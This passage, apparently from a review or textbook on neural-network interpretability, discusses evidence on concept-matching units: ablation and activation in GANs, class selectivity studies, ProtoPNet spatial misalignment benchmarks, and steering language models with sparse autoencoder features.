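The second experiment by Bau and colleagues is a more direct test because they selected units by how well each one matched a concept. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic pictures, in this case of churches. A unit in a GAN is active before the picture exists, so it can't be detecting objects in it, and they instead compared each unit's active region with the objects in the finished picture.

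Switching off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree", out of 512 in one layer of the generator, reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. These units evidently help to draw trees and not much else, but nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must draw trees too.

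Bau and colleagues also forced the 20 best-matching door units to be highly active at different places in the picture. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in a tree or the sky. The door units help produce doors, but whether a door appears also depends on what the rest of the network is generating there.

### Do selective units matter more than others?

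Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found no such link between what a unit responds to and how much it matters. They measured class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit prefers one of the classes that the network has to recognise:

Selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here *μ_max* is the unit's highest average activation for any class, and *μ_rest* is its average activation over all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for pelicans and 0.1 for other birds has a selectivity of 0.8.

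They switched off units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which is also high for units that are informative about several classes, gave similar results.

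These results may conflict less with the ski resort experiment than they seem to. Morcos and colleagues measured damage over all classes, whereas removing a selective unit should mainly affect one class. If the scene classifier could no longer recognise one scene of average difficulty, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.15 percentage points. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images.

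Redundancy is another possible explanation. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that repeated the test with single units and got the same result. When the study removed several units together, however, it found signs that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

### Training networks with more or less selectivity

Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network has learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

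Loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

A negative *α* penalises selective units, and a positive *α* rewards them. The table shows the effect of reducing selectivity in three image classifiers.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | No significant change |
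| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | About −1 point |

In the first row, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. When selectivity was rewarded instead, even the smallest reward tested significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and a large one reduced it to about 25%.

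Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had just moved the selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, as in the rotation experiment with AlexNet. They searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. These sums also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not just moved to mixtures.

The timing of the penalty may matter, though. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units are important for learning in the first passes through the training data, but a finished network may no longer depend on them.

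These experiments show that a network can do without much class selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. For example, a classifier trained with a penalty on class selectivity may recognise ski resorts in some other way, while one trained without the penalty depends on its snow unit.

### Class selectivity is not homogeneity

Class selectivity concerns the classes the network predicts, whereas homogeneity concerns any concept people have labelled. In a classifier of bird species, a perfect beak detector that is equally active for every species has a selectivity of zero. A unit that responds to beaks, legs and twigs, but only in photographs of pelicans, has a selectivity of 1, though it may have low purity for every part.

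The index can also be high for a unit that responds to two classes. A unit that is equally active on two of ten classes and inactive on the rest has a selectivity of 0.8. With 200 classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, its selectivity is 0.99, because the second class hardly affects the average over the other 199. The unit's purity for either class is 0.5 if the classes are equally common.

The results therefore don't carry over directly to homogeneity. Morcos and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their findings apply to selectivity for features, because they did not measure it. Leavitt and Morcos say their findings are limited to convolutional image classifiers. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, the units that best matched concepts were important for many classes, which is almost the opposite of class selectivity.

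Zhang, Wu and Zhu come closer to testing homogeneity with their interpretable filters, because their training encouraged each filter to represent one part of one category. This training raised accuracy on one of the two tasks, so making units more consistent is not always harmful, even when it also makes them more class-selective.

### Does a prototype depend on the patch it highlights?

ProtoPNet's final layer adds up the prototypes' similarity scores, so each prototype affects the output by design. But a prototype's score may depend on more than the patch that the user sees, because a deep network's feature vector for one region can depend on pixels far outside that region. A prototype whose patch always shows a beak may therefore get part of its activation from the branch behind the bird.

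Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure this dependence on CUB-200-2011. For each test photograph, they take the most active prototype and draw a box around the top 10% of its activation map. They then make small changes to the pixels outside the box, in 40 steps, each chosen to reduce the prototype's activation. If the prototype depended only on the patch, these changes would have no effect. The benchmark has three main measures:

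Location change = 1 − IoU(box before, box after)

Activation change = (activation before − activation after) / activation before

Rank change = how many more prototypes of other classes are now more active than this one

Their remedy has two parts. The first covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, so the network can't rely on distant details always being visible. The second passes each image through the network twice, once complete and once with everything outside a prototype's patch blacked out, and penalises differences between the two activation maps. The table gives the results for ProtoPNet.

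| | Ordinary training | Covering rectangles only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location change | 24.0% | 16.7% | 8.5% |
| Activation change | 23.7% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Rank change | 13.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy, original images | 76.4% | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy, changed images | 68.2% | 77.0% | 74.0% |

The full remedy did not reduce accuracy on the original images, but its second part increased training time by an average of 40%. Covering rectangles adds almost no training time and gave most of the improvement in activation and rank, along with the highest accuracy. In another network, ProtoTree, combining the rectangles with the second part at its strongest setting reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 72.4%, but a weaker setting avoided this loss.

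These figures come from changes designed to fool the network, so they don't show how often an ordinary background would affect a prototype. But Sacha and colleagues cite *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) for the finding that prototypes are also not robust to less contrived changes such as JPEG compression, which barely alters how a photograph looks. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that patches a network treats as similar may not look similar to people. A purity score would not detect a prototype's dependence on the background, because it records only which part is inside the patch.

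### Matching and steering in language models

Researchers can also test a unit by increasing its activity, which is called steering in language models. They usually add the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature to the model's residual stream and check whether the text changes as they would expect from the feature's label.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates what activates a feature from what the feature does. It scores each feature on both, starting from the words that the feature's direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well these words match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on the text the model writes. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when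 they seemed relevant to the concept. So a feature for "beak" could be reliably active on text about beaks without making the model write about them.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares whole autoencoders. The rank correlation between an autoencoder's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was about 0.30 (Kendall's tau). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest for autoencoders with few active features and was sometimes negative for those with more.

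One reason for the gap may be that models detect a state along one direction and act on it along another. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured angles of 78° to 83° between the two directions in three families of language models, for behaviour related to factual uncertainty. At those angles, a step along the detecting direction moves the model only 12–20% as far (the cosine of the angle) along the direction that changes its behaviour. A direction found by detection is therefore a poor choice for control. The two directions are still somewhat related, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be even closer to 90°.

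A concept can also be easy to detect from coordinates that have little effect individually. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used patterns of positive and negative values in a model's raw coordinates to detect concepts in running text, with an average AUC of 0.82 to 0.96. Reversing these signs made the model less likely to produce words for the concept, but only when about 200 to 500 coordinates were reversed together. Reversing the signs of random coordinates had no effect. The intervention could suppress a concept but not induce it, so a method that removes a concept may not be able to steer the model toward it.

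Other features have the expected effect but also unwanted ones. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences, across 13 kinds of grammatical rule. Switching these features off generally made the models rate ungrammatical sentences as more likely, as expected if the features detect errors. But in most cases it also affected grammatical sentences, so the features were not specific to errors. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) also found that steering with one feature usually has side effects. These were partly predictable, but the best predictor differed between models.

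Feature absorption can also make removal incomplete. In the earlier example, switching off the beak feature would leave the information about beaks that the pelican feature supplies, even though the beak feature has perfect purity.
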